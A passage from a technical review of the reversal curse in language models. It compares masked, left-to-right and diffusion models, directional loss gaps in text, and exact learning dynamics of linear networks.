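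On Simple Reversal, Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried hiding different combinations of tokens. The left-to-right model showed some reverse recall with every combination that sometimes hid A, and none with the others. In the masked language model, only the variant that hid both A and B gave reliable reverse recall; hiding A alone was not enough.

The simple account does not predict this difference, but word order may be part of the reason. In the left-to-right model, the copy in the prompt puts B before the A that the model has to write, which is also the order of a reverse query. In the masked model, the blank comes before B in a forward sentence with A hidden but after B in the reverse query, so what the model learns in one arrangement has to carry over to the other.

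Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested the prediction about forward queries. They trained a masked model on forward sentences, hiding A and the relation but never B. They then gave it A and the relation and asked for B, as in the training sentences. Accuracy was 0%, although B had been visible in every step. Nothing was reversed, so this result cannot be due to the meaning of "is" or to difficulty with inverse relations, which might explain the reverse failures. The researchers point out that developers often train chatbots only on answers, not on questions, which may leave models unable to produce information that appeared only in questions.

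The successful models had also learned more than an association between two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. Simple Reversal gave the same result.

### One entry or two

A model that passes the reverse test might store each fact once, in a form it can use in both directions, or store each direction separately. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared vectors inside the networks' MLP layers at the point where the model gives its answer. They took one vector as the model completed "A > B" with B, and another as it completed the reversed statement "B < A" with A. They measured the cosine distance between the two, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, and averaged it over twenty facts. In both kinds of model, the forward and reverse vectors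 were far apart. In the masked model, the reverse vector was about as far from the forward one as the vector for an unrelated fact was.

Two vectors could be far apart and still be systematically related. For example, the model might turn any fact's vector into the vector for its reverse by adding one fixed vector. To test for this, the researchers subtracted the vector for each reverse fact from the vector for its forward fact. They did the same for pairs of different facts, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

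In the left-to-right model, the classifier could not distinguish true reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused true reversals with pairs of facts that shared a first entity. Neither model seemed to have a general "reverse this fact" direction, and Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that each model stores a fact and its reverse as separate entries.

A linear memory would do the same, since baᵀ and abᵀ are separate matrices that have to be added separately. But the evidence from the networks is indirect. One of the two vectors has to lead to the answer B and the other to the answer A, so they would differ to some extent even if both drew on the same stored fact in an earlier layer. The classifier can also detect only linear patterns, a limitation noted in the paper. The paper is inconsistent about which model clusters facts with the same first entity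 more strongly. It is the left-to-right model according to the reported distances, but the masked model according to the discussion.

Kitouni and colleagues report evidence that suggests the opposite. They projected a small model's entity vectors onto two dimensions. After training with a variable masking rate, the entities formed a regular pattern that extended to facts the model had seen in only one order. Ordinary training produced no such pattern. The pattern suggests some shared structure, but a two-dimensional projection cannot show whether the model uses that structure to answer reverse queries.

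### From a blank before B to a blank after it

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with all blanks and filling them in over several steps. Training hides a random share of each document's tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to predict the hidden ones using bidirectional attention. Two such models are LLaDA, with eight billion parameters, and Dream, with seven billion.

Masked diffusion models can reverse many facts after training in only one order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports that, on pairs of parents and children, LLaDA and Dream answered between 44% and 54% of reverse queries, while three left-to-right models answered between 0.5% and 16%. On T-REx, a dataset with many kinds of relation, LLaDA reached 81.5% and Dream 35%, and no left-to-right model exceeded 3%. *DiffER* (2026) finds that diffusion models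 still show some reversal curse, and traces it to names that are only partly hidden, data that favours one order, and missing inverse relations.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that the usual explanation, that random masking trains the model to predict in both directions, is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "____ is B", but the reverse query is "B is ____". The evidence and the answer are the same, but the blank is on the other side, and the training objective doesn't require the model to treat the two cases alike.

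The paper's explanation uses a model with one attention layer. The score that this model gives to A at a blank in position i is

z(A) = Σ α(i,k) Y(A, xₖ), summed over all positions k,

where xₖ is the token at position k, α(i,k) is the share of attention that the blank pays to it, and Y(A, xₖ) is the support that this token gives to the answer A. Y is the same kind of table as the six-by-six matrix for the three celebrities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Hiding A and leaving B visible trains the entry in row A and column B, which belongs to the block that left-to-right training leaves empty.

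This entry, Y(A,B), does not depend on where B is in the sentence. Many current models represent word order with relative positional encodings, which use the distance between two tokens to adjust how strongly one attends to the other but don't change the information that passes between them. So "____ is B" and "B is ____" use the same entry and differ only in how strongly the blank attends to B.

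If B appears once, the derivative of the forward loss with respect to this entry is

−α(1 − p(A)),

where α is the attention paid to B and p(A) is the probability that the model currently gives to A. This is always negative, so gradient descent always raises the entry. It also lowers the entries in B's column for every other answer.

### The first-order result

To find out whether such a step helps with the reverse query, the paper calculates the gradient overlap between the two losses, counting only the weights in B's column. It equals

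α_fwd α_rev [(1 − p_fwd(A))(1 − p_rev(A)) + Σ p_fwd(C) p_rev(C)],

where the sum runs over every answer C other than A, and the labels show whether a quantity belongs to the forward sentence or the reverse query. Every factor is positive, so the overlap is too.

Suppose there are ten possible answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.1 in both sentences. Suppose also that the attention weight from the blank to B is 0.5 in the forward sentence and 0.4 in the reverse query. The overlap is 0.5 × 0.4 × (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.18. A training step of size 0.1 on the forward sentence would lower the reverse loss by about 0.018, although the model never trains on the reverse query. In a left-to-right model of the same kind, the overlap is exactly zero.

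The result is "first-order" because it describes the effect of a very small step. It leaves out changes to the attention weights and does not predict how accurate the model will become.

The transfer could still fail if the blank in the reverse query gives B too little attention for the stored entry to be used. Two common positional encodings affect this differently. ALiBi adds a fixed amount to the attention score for each unit of distance, so the forward and reverse scores for B differ only by a constant and are perfectly correlated. RoPE rotates the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on the distance. The paper proves that the expected correlation under RoPE is at least 0.337 when B is up to fifty tokens from the blank, for three common vector sizes. The proof assumes that the vectors vary in a particular way, which the paper calls an idealization. In trained one-layer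 models, one part of this assumption held in only a little over half of the cases measured.

### Changing only the positional encoding

The most direct test used sequences of zeros containing one lowercase letter and its uppercase partner. The lowercase letter always came first in training and second in the reverse test. A one-layer left-to-right model learned the forward order almost perfectly but scored 0% in reverse. The researchers then trained one-layer diffusion models that differed only in their positional encoding. Absolute encoding adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector, so the information a token passes on depends on its position.

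| Sequence length | Direction | Absolute | RoPE | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forward | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| 10 | Reverse | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | Forward | 97.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| 20 | Reverse | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

All three models had the same masking objective and bidirectional attention, and all learned the forward order. But their reverse scores ranged from 11.5% to almost 100%, and the models ranked as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the training objective alone does not determine how well a model reverses facts.

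The evidence from large models is less direct. During forward-only training on parents and children, LLaDA's attention scores for the two arrangements were positively correlated, as were the gradients of the two losses. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer. Dream showed the same pattern more weakly, perhaps because its developers built it from a left-to-right model. These observations fit the theory but do not establish that LLaDA stores its facts in position-independent entries like Y(A,B).

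The paper's proofs cover only one layer. A deep diffusion model also has MLP layers, attention heads with different roles, and connections that carry information past each layer, and it fills in blanks over repeated rounds. The paper doesn't explain how the effects in one layer combine across many layers and rounds, how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of", or what would stop the model from reversing facts that shouldn't be reversed.

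### Shared storage and separate entries

The theory says that forward and reverse share storage, while Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that forward and reverse facts have separate entries. The two claims are compatible because "forward" means something different in each. In the diffusion theory, both the forward sentence and the reverse query ask for A given B:

| Task | Given | Answer | Entry in Y |
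|---|---|---|---|
| "A is ____" | A | B | Y(B,A) |
| "____ is B" | B | A | Y(A,B) |
| "B is ____" | B | A | Y(A,B) |

The theory concerns the last two rows, which share an entry. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the first row with the third, and these also have different entries in the theory. Training Y(A,B) does not fill in Y(B,A), which agrees with their finding that a masked model cannot recall B if it never had to predict B. Comparing the second row with the third would test the theory more directly in a deep network.

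Two of their other results are harder to reconcile with a one-layer model. Hiding A alone should be enough to train Y(A,B), but it did not reliably produce reverse recall in their masked language model. And if support for "femp" depended only on the presence of "glon", the models would also favor "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. They never did this, so what they stored must depend on the relation and the word order as well as on the entity. Learned absolute positions might explain part of this in BERT, but a single table of token pairs cannot represent a dependence on relation and word order. The same limitation affects the identity bridge, where Ma and colleagues had to build opposite vectors for inverse relations into their one-layer model.

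## Telling one-way recall from other directional gaps

A language model can do worse in one direction than in the other without having the reversal curse. The curse concerns a single model that is trained in one order and tested in the other. Other research trains a separate model for each direction and compares their losses. Each of these models is trained on the task it is tested on, so neither has the empty block of weights that explains the curse in a linear memory. The gaps between such models and the curse need different explanations, though researchers often discuss them together, and a linear model reproduces only some of the gaps.

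### The same total in either order

The entropy of X, written H(X), is the average of −log p(X) under the true probabilities. It is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor of X can reach. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the same quantity for predicting Y when X is known. The probability of a pair is both p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y), and taking logarithms and averaging gives

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

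A perfect model that reads X first has the same total loss as one that reads Y first. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for whole texts read in any fixed order.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives the example of the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Reading forwards, a perfect model has a loss of ln 9, or 2.20 nats, on each factor and none on the product. Reading backwards, it has a loss of 1.91 on the final 2, because 12 of the 81 products end in 2. Four of those 12 products equal 12, so the loss on the 1 is 1.10. Those four have different second factors, so the loss on the 4 is 1.39, and the 3 is then certain. The total is ln 81, or about 4.39 nats, in both directions, although the loss falls on different tokens.

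For thirty one-to-one facts, even the separate entropy terms are the same in both directions. Whichever comes first, the name or the description, has an entropy of 3.40 nats, and the other then has zero entropy because the first determines it. The reversal curse occurs in exactly this case, so a difference in entropy cannot be its cause.

The identity also implies that, averaged over all positions, the text before a token is exactly as informative about it as the text after it. Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LEDOM*, trained right-to-left models with two and seven billion parameters, which ended with higher losses than matching left-to-right models. They suggest that the preceding text is more informative on average, but the identity rules this out, so the gap must come from something the models failed to learn.

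Yin and colleagues also report that their model resolves the reversal curse, because it can supply J.K. Rowling when given "is the author of Harry Potter". For a model that reads right to left, this is a forward query. Such a model would probably have the curse in the opposite direction.

### Lines with and without a direction

For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the total loss depends on the variance of the first variable multiplied by the variance left in the second once the first is known. In the earlier example, X has variance 1, Y has variance 4, and their correlation is 0.8. Knowing X leaves a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 in Y, while knowing Y leaves 0.36 in X. The products, 1 × 1.44 and 4 × 0.36, both equal 1.44. A linear Gaussian model therefore has no preferred direction, as long as each direction is fitted separately, which plug-in reversal does not do.

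Other kinds of noise can break the symmetry. Janzing (2009), in *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity*, explains that a straight line with independent noise can describe two related variables X and Y in both directions only if they are jointly Gaussian. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X plus a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Y is then exactly a linear function of X plus independent noise, but predicting X from Y requires a jump from 0 to 1 as Y passes 1, which a straight line can't describe. A perfect predictor still has the same total loss in both orders, but a predictor limited to straight lines does worse backwards.

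This difference can reveal which way a recording ran. In earlier work that Janzing describes, a test based on it was right for about 82% of the brain recordings it classified. At that setting, however, it classified only about 4% of the 1,180 available. So even a linear model can have an arrow of time when the data suit its limits in only one direction.

### The gap in real text

Claude Shannon asked people in 1951 to guess the next letter of a text or the previous one. Guessing backwards seemed much harder to them, but their scores were only slightly worse. Papadopoulos and colleagues found a similarly small difference in language models. They trained pairs of transformers on the same web text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. With 405 million parameters, the English losses were 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards. The table lists how much higher the backward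 loss was at several model sizes.

| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

The gap also grew with context length. It appeared in all eleven languages tested and in large enough networks of two older designs without attention. Four repeated runs in Greek gave a gap of 2.46%, with an uncertainty of 0.18 points, so random starting weights do not explain it.

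Luo and colleagues criticize several earlier comparisons, including that of Papadopoulos and colleagues, for retraining the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on reversed text. The objection matters little here, because Papadopoulos and colleagues did so only as an extra check and the gap hardly changed. In their own stricter experiment, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models with up to 774 million parameters on neuroscience papers. They also found a small advantage for reading forwards, which grew with model size. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, found that backward losses were 2.1% to 2.4% higher than forward losses in models with two and eight billion parameters. Their right-to-left models nevertheless scored higher on four of eleven multiple-choice tests, where they chose the answer that made the question most likely.

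These gaps are tiny compared with the reversal curse. An increase of 0.022 nats means the backward model typically assigns the correct English token a probability about 2% lower, whereas the curse leaves reverse recall at chance. The nine-point gap that Calderon and colleagues found on Wikipedia facts is more like the curse because a single model answers in both directions.

The gap contradicts a prediction in *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), which argues that the next-token loss does not depend on direction and that matched training runs on forward and reversed text should have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof reverses both the text and the mask that hides later tokens from the model, which only restores the original task. Real right-to-left training keeps the usual mask, so the network has a different problem to learn, although the lowest possible total loss is the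 same.

Another measure uses a single model to score a text and then the same text reversed. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) distinguishes this from training a second model on reversed text. The chain rule does not apply to the single-model measure, because a reversed text is a different text with its own probability.

### Easy to compute, hard to undo

If perfect models would do equally well in both directions, a gap has to come from what is hard for real models to compute or learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. Each of their strings contained two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. Multiplying the primes is much easier than recovering them from the product. The entropy is 17.6 nats in either order, but a transformer's loss was 22.2 nats forwards and about 30 backwards. Given the product,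 it learned almost nothing about the larger prime, gaining 0.57 of a possible 8.98 nats.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) turns this into a theorem about one-way permutations, which are one-to-one functions that are easy to compute but no efficient method can invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography assumes something similar. Let X be a random string of n bits and Y the output of such a function on X. For the best polynomial-time predictors, the total loss from predicting Y and then X exceeds the total loss from predicting X and then Y by an amount that grows faster than log n. As a corollary, no efficient model that fits the forward direction can also obey Bayes' rule.

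Bayes' rule can identify one of the thirty invented celebrities with only thirty forward queries, but the same search over 100-bit strings would have to cover about 10³⁰ candidates. Computational hardness can therefore explain why nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a large product, but not why a model fails to name the director of "A Journey Through Time".

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* includes a less extreme case, an experiment on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the board followed by the moves. Working out the board from the moves is simple, but working out the moves from the board is much harder. Models with enough computing power had a higher loss when the board came first, while those with little had similar losses in both orders, much as small language models showed almost no arrow of time.

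### A sparse map with a dense inverse

Ordinary text contains few products of large primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a milder source of asymmetry and found it in linear maps. In their "linear languages", each sentence is a random string of bits x followed by a second string y = Mx, where M is an invertible matrix of zeros and ones and arithmetic is modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). A matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero, and they point out that the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually less sparse.

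An eight-by-eight example makes this concrete. Put ones on the diagonal of M and directly below it, and zeros everywhere else. Then

y₁ = x₁, and yₖ = xₖ₋₁ + xₖ for k from 2 to 8.

M has 8 + 7 = 15 ones. To undo it, add up the first k bits of y. Every x except xₖ appears twice in that sum and cancels, which leaves

xₖ = y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ.

The inverse matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal and everywhere below it, a total of 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. Here is one sentence of this language:

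| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Computing y₈ from x requires only two bits, x₇ and x₈, whereas computing x₈ from y requires adding all eight bits of y modulo 2. Here they sum to 6, so x₈ is 0. A learner that has to discover which bits matter therefore has more bits to identify when it predicts x₈ from y.

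The count of ones overstates the difficulty for this particular matrix, because a model that writes its answer one bit at a time can compute xₖ as yₖ + xₖ₋₁, where xₖ₋₁ is a bit it has already written. A typical sparse matrix need not have such a shortcut.

The asymmetry also depends on the learner. Someone who knew the language was linear could recover either matrix from eight suitable examples by solving a set of equations. Ordinary regression would fail in both directions because the sum of two random bits modulo 2 is uncorrelated with either bit, so every fitted slope is zero except the one linking x₁ and y₁. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a transformer, which is not linear, and found that it learned sparser maps more easily.

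They also taught models a 20-bit language and then changed a few entries of its forward matrix. After 400 more training steps, the forward models had adapted slightly better:

| Entries changed | Forward loss | Backward loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 ± 0.009 | 0.353 ± 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.354 ± 0.007 | 0.371 ± 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.367 ± 0.014 | 0.387 ± 0.013 |

The first difference is within the margin of error, and the others are small. From this, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that human language favours reading forwards because people learn and teach it in that direction. Changes that are simple in the forward direction are more likely to catch on, and their inverses tend to be more complicated. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it on real languages.

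A linear toy model thus captures a directional asymmetry in how easily each direction is learned. The backward model trains on the backward task and can in principle master it, but needs more training. In the reversal curse, more training on the same facts does not help the model recall them in reverse.

### Random strings and the entropy floor

A directional gap in real text could come from the language or from the network. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) tried to isolate the network's effect by replacing language with 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings, A and B. Each A had one B, but K different A's shared each B. The entropy of B given A is therefore zero, while the entropy of A given B is log K, because even a perfect model has to divide its probability among K strings. Sahasrabudhe subtracted this entropy, the lowest achievable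 loss, from the measured loss and called the remainder the excess loss.

One network was GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, trained from scratch separately for each direction. The other was an MLP that output all eight characters at once. The table lists GPT-2's losses before subtracting the floor, then the gap in excess loss for both networks.

| K | Distinct B's | GPT-2 loss, A to B | GPT-2 loss, B to A | Floor, log K | GPT-2 gap | MLP gap |
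|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0.91 | 3.68 | 1.61 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.08 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Sahasrabudhe concludes that training causal transformers, which read strictly from left to right, involves a "directional friction" that does not depend on language, but the evidence for this is weak.

GPT-2's loss from B to A hardly changes with K. The gap appears because its loss from A to B falls from 3.60 to 0.67 as that task gets easier. When K is 8, the network has to learn to write only 5,000 different strings from A to B, compared with 40,000 from B to A at any K. The two tasks therefore differ in how much the network must memorize as well as in entropy, and subtracting log K corrects only for entropy.

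The floor is also doubtful. Log K is the minimum loss for a whole string, but the reported losses look like averages per token, the usual software default. For GPT-2, the floor should then be log K divided by the number of tokens in a string. An MLP that picks each character independently must spread its probability across possible characters at almost every position, so its minimum loss per character is close to log K. Using the correct floor would make GPT-2's gap larger, so this problem does not account for the gap, but it makes the figures for the two networks not comparable.

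The MLP also trained at a higher learning rate and for 50 passes through the data, compared with 20 for GPT-2. At K = 1, GPT-2's loss was still 3.60 while the MLP's was about 0.5, so GPT-2 was far from finished learning. A gap at that stage may reflect only which task a network learns first.

GPT-2 showed almost no gap when it started from its pretrained weights, and this result counts most against the conclusion. The gap was 0.06 nats at K = 5, and at K = 8 the excess loss was 0.18 nats lower from B to A than from A to B. The architecture was the same, so it cannot produce the gap on its own.

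These results don't bear directly on the reversal curse, because GPT-2 did equally well in both directions at K = 1, the case of one-to-one facts. Sahasrabudhe also warns against extending the results to natural language.

### A plateau at log K

A second experiment, in *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026), made the one-to-many direction solvable by adding a two-character selector z to the input. Each six-character string B again had K partners A, and z picked out one of them. A model that ignores z cannot get its loss below log K, while one that uses both B and z can reach zero.

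A small four-layer transformer did the first before the second. Within a few hundred steps its loss fell to almost exactly log K and stayed there, often for thousands of steps, before dropping sharply towards zero. This plateau lasted about 1,600 steps with 10,000 examples, whether K was 5 or 36, and about 3,950 steps with 20,000 examples, so its length depended on the size of the dataset and not on K, the amount of ambiguity.

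The drop happened for all the strings at about the same time. The model was counted as having mastered a B if it got at least 80% of that B's partners right. Halfway through the wait, it had mastered none of 200 sampled B's. At one and a half times the wait, it had mastered 99% of them when K was 10. This suggests it learned a general way to use the selector rather than memorizing the strings one by one.

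Sahasrabudhe then compared this task with predicting B from A, which needs no selector. Predicting B took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long. At K = 5, it took 2,650 steps, compared with 600 for predicting A from B and z. At K = 36, the figures were 13,050 and 7,600. The suggested reason is that the A's belonging to one B form a group, a structure the network can reuse, whereas it has to memorize each mapping from A to B separately.

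In the earlier experiment, A to B was the easier direction. But the tasks differ, since only one includes a selector. In the later one, B is also longer than A, so the network has to write six characters when going from A to B and four when going from B to A. Each comparison used a single random start, and in related runs the waits varied widely between starts. Together, the experiments do not support a general rule that transformers find inversion harder, and which direction is slower depends on how the task is built.

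A two-layer linear network behaved differently from the transformer. It reached log K and was still there after 30,000 steps, without ever making use of z. The reason is that a linear network can only add the influence of z to the influence of B. Suppose that the first character of the answer is a or b, as follows:

| | Selector z₁ | Selector z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| String B₁ | a | b |
| String B₂ | b | a |

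Let s be the score of a minus the score of b. In a linear network, s = f(B) + g(z), where f depends only on the string and g only on the selector. The two cells with a require

f(B₁) + g(z₁) > 0 and f(B₂) + g(z₂) > 0,

so the sum of all four numbers must be positive. The two cells with b require

f(B₁) + g(z₂) < 0 and f(B₂) + g(z₁) < 0,

so the same sum must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both. A nonlinear layer removes the contradiction because it can compute a feature that is active only when B₁ and z₁ occur together.

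The contradiction arises because different answers share characters. If each of the four answers were a separate token, adding would be enough. Each answer could get one point for its own string and one for its own selector, and the right answer would win by two points to one. A linear memory that adds the vector for an entity to the vector for a relation can therefore work when every answer is its own token. When names are made of several shared tokens, the same contradiction can arise as in the linear network.

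The table sets these effects beside the reversal curse.

| Phenomenon | What researchers measure | Does a linear model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | Whether one model, trained on a fact in one order, can recall it in the other | Yes, if it is a linear memory with nearly orthogonal vectors |
| Arrow of time in text | The total losses of two models, one for each reading order | Not if it is linear and Gaussian, since both totals are then equal |
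| Linear languages | How easily a transformer learns a map and its inverse | In part: the map is linear modulo 2, but the learner is not linear |
| Random strings with K partners | Loss above the entropy floor, with separate training for each direction | Not tested |
| Strings with a selector | How long a network takes to start using the selector | Only the plateau, which a linear network never leaves |

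## Where exact solutions stop: nonlinear layers, depth and unknown data

A linear network never learns to use the selector, but a small transformer does, so a theory that covered only linear models would miss some of what transformers can do. After deriving the two regression lines, Wu and colleagues write that theoretical explanations of the reversal curse "are limited to linear regression and cannot extend beyond it".

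They give two reasons why the exact solution for linear regression doesn't extend to deep networks. Regression has explicit formulas for its slope and intercept, but a deep network has no such closed form for its weights. Any formula would also have to use unknown statistics of the distributions behind the names and descriptions. These problems are separate, since a closed form can depend on unknown statistics, and a model can lack a closed form even when we know every training example.

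The claim was already out of date as a description of the literature when it appeared in July 2024, because Zhu and colleagues had posted their theorems on bilinear models and one-layer transformers two months earlier. Each of the two reasons given for it still holds for some models but not for others.

### What a model needs to know about its data

The formulas for both regression lines contain only five numbers: the averages of X and Y, their variances and their covariance. Any two datasets that agree on these five have the same lines, however different their scatterplots look. Wu and colleagues note that their calculation works for any distributions with finite second moments, which means that X² and Y² have finite averages. Not knowing the distribution is hardly a problem for regression, since a modest sample is enough to estimate the five numbers.

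One nonlinear unit changes this. A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of MLP layers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose we predict Y as max(0, wX), where X follows a standard normal distribution and w is the only weight. Consider two datasets:

- In the noisy line, Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and has average 0 and variance 0.363.
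- In the bent line, Y = X + |X| − E|X|, with no noise. E|X| is about 0.798, so Y is 2X − 0.798 when X is positive and −0.798 when X is negative.

| | Noisy line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of Y | 1.363 | 1.363 |
| Covariance of X and Y | 1 | 1 |
| Forward line | Y = X | Y = X |
| Reverse regression | X = 0.73Y | X = 0.73Y |
| Best w for the ReLU | 1 | 1.36 |

To get the last row, write X₊ for max(0, X). For positive w, the prediction is wX₊, and setting the derivative of the average squared error to zero gives

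w = E[Y X₊] / E[X₊²].

The denominator is ½, because X₊² equals X² half the time and 0 otherwise. For the noisy line, the numerator is also ½, so w = 1. For the bent line, the numerator is 2 × ½ − 0.798 × E[X₊]. Since E[X₊] is 0.399, this comes to 0.682, and w = 1.36. A negative w does worse in both cases. The best weights still differ if the output has an adjustable intercept, at 1.47 for the noisy line and 2 for the bent line.

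The ReLU fit depends on how Y behaves when X is positive, which cannot be calculated from the five numbers. This model still has a closed form, but it uses a different average. It no longer has one if the threshold is also learned, as in max(0, wX + c). For positive w, the unit is then active when X is above −c/w, so the averages in the formula depend on the weights we are trying to find. In a deep network, the inputs to each unit also depend on the weights of earlier layers.

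Unknown data matters less for the reversal curse than this example might suggest. Given a training set and a starting point, gradient descent doesn't depend on the distribution the training set came from, and people who study the curse usually write the training set themselves. When x and y are one-hot vectors for two tokens, second moments even determine the whole distribution, because each entry of the matrix E[yxᵀ] is the probability of one pair. Once the input also contains a relation, second moments are no longer enough. They give how often an answer occurs with each entity and with each relation, but not with each combination of the two. Without those joint frequencies, the linear network couldn't use its selector.

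For ordinary text, not knowing the structure of the data is a serious obstacle to exact solutions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) is optimistic about theory in general, but it lists the structure of natural data among the open problems.

### A closed form for deep linear networks

The survey *Neural networks* (2023) describes the gold standard for theory as an exact solution of how learning proceeds, for any depth and any data. It says this is possible if the network is linear and the loss is squared error. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the solution in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

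A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, for example W₂W₁x. The product of the matrices is itself a matrix, so the network can compute only what a linear memory can. But it learns differently, because the gradient for W₁ contains W₂ and the gradient for W₂ contains W₁.

Let C be the sum of yxᵀ over the training examples. A singular value decomposition splits C into outer products,

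C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the input patterns v are orthogonal to one another, as are the output patterns u, and all have length 1. Each term is a mode, and its singular value s measures how strongly the data link that input pattern to that output pattern.

Let m be the strength with which the network has learned one mode so far. It is a product pq, where p measures the connection from the input pattern to the hidden units and q the connection from there to the output pattern. Under gradient descent,

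τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where t counts passes through the data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

τ dm/dt = 2m(s − m).

With a starting strength of m₀, the solution is

m(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀).

This is an S-shaped curve. The strength grows very slowly while m is small, then rises quickly and levels off at s.

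For example, suppose that Maria and Raul both live in Paris, but she is a chef and he is a pilot. The inputs are one-hot vectors for the two people, and the outputs are scores for Paris, chef and pilot. C then has two modes. One links what Maria and Raul have in common to the outputs and has s = √3, or 1.73. The other links the difference between them to the difference between chef and pilot, with s = 1. If both start at 0.001, the formula gives the following progress, as a share of the final strength:

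| Time, in units of τ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | 2% | 37% | 95% | 99.8% | 100% |
| How they differ | 1% | 5% | 29% | 75% | 96% |

The network learns the stronger pattern first. At time 3 it knows that both people live in Paris but only partly distinguishes their jobs.

The formula needs several assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally strong, as one-hot vectors are when each appears once. The steps must be tiny. The starting weights must already line up with the modes, so that the modes don't interfere with one another, and each mode must start with p equal to q. Saxe and colleagues also derived the equation for a network with L matrices:

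τ dm/dt = L m^(2 − 2/L) (s − m).

For L = 1, this reduces to the linear memory, whose error shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time. For L = 2, this is the equation above.

Saxe and colleagues tested the two-matrix formula on 32 inputs with 1,000 features each. It was a reasonable approximation even when the weights started small and random, without the alignment it assumes. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer also learned at about the predicted pace, but they warn that this probably depends on the task. They do not expect the formula to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime.

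Adding more linear layers does not fix the reversal curse. As in the linear memory, if names and descriptions are one-hot vectors and only names serve as inputs during training, the columns of W₁ for descriptions keep their small starting values. A reverse query therefore produces a small hidden vector that depends only on those starting values, and training has fitted the later matrices to map hidden vectors to descriptions rather than names.

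The two main types of solvable model are deep linear networks, which are linear in their inputs but not in their weights, and models that are linear in their weights but not in their inputs. For models that are nonlinear in both, Simon and colleagues list special cases, such as two-layer networks whose units square their inputs, but report that "no unified framework has emerged". Letting the number of units per layer go to infinity also makes networks easier to analyse, but in the most tractable version of this limit the hidden vectors hardly change during training, so that version cannot describe a network that learns a better way to represent its entities.

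### Exact results without a formula

Theorems about a trained network can be proved without solving for its weights. Zhu and colleagues bound the reversal loss throughout training without a formula for how Θ changes, and Ma and colleagues describe the endpoint of training as the solution of a max-margin problem.

The second approach extends to deep nonlinear networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The single ReLU has this property, since doubling w doubles max(0, wX). Doubling all the weights in a stack of L such layers without intercepts multiplies the output by 2^L. But for most deep networks, we don't know what the resulting solution looks like. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether such networks minimize any precise measure of complexity.

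For the reversal curse, a short symmetry argument gives an exact result at any depth. It applies to n facts whose names and descriptions are single tokens. The argument assumes that every training example ends with the description, that the model has separate input and output vectors for each token, and that the input vectors start as independent random draws from the same distribution.

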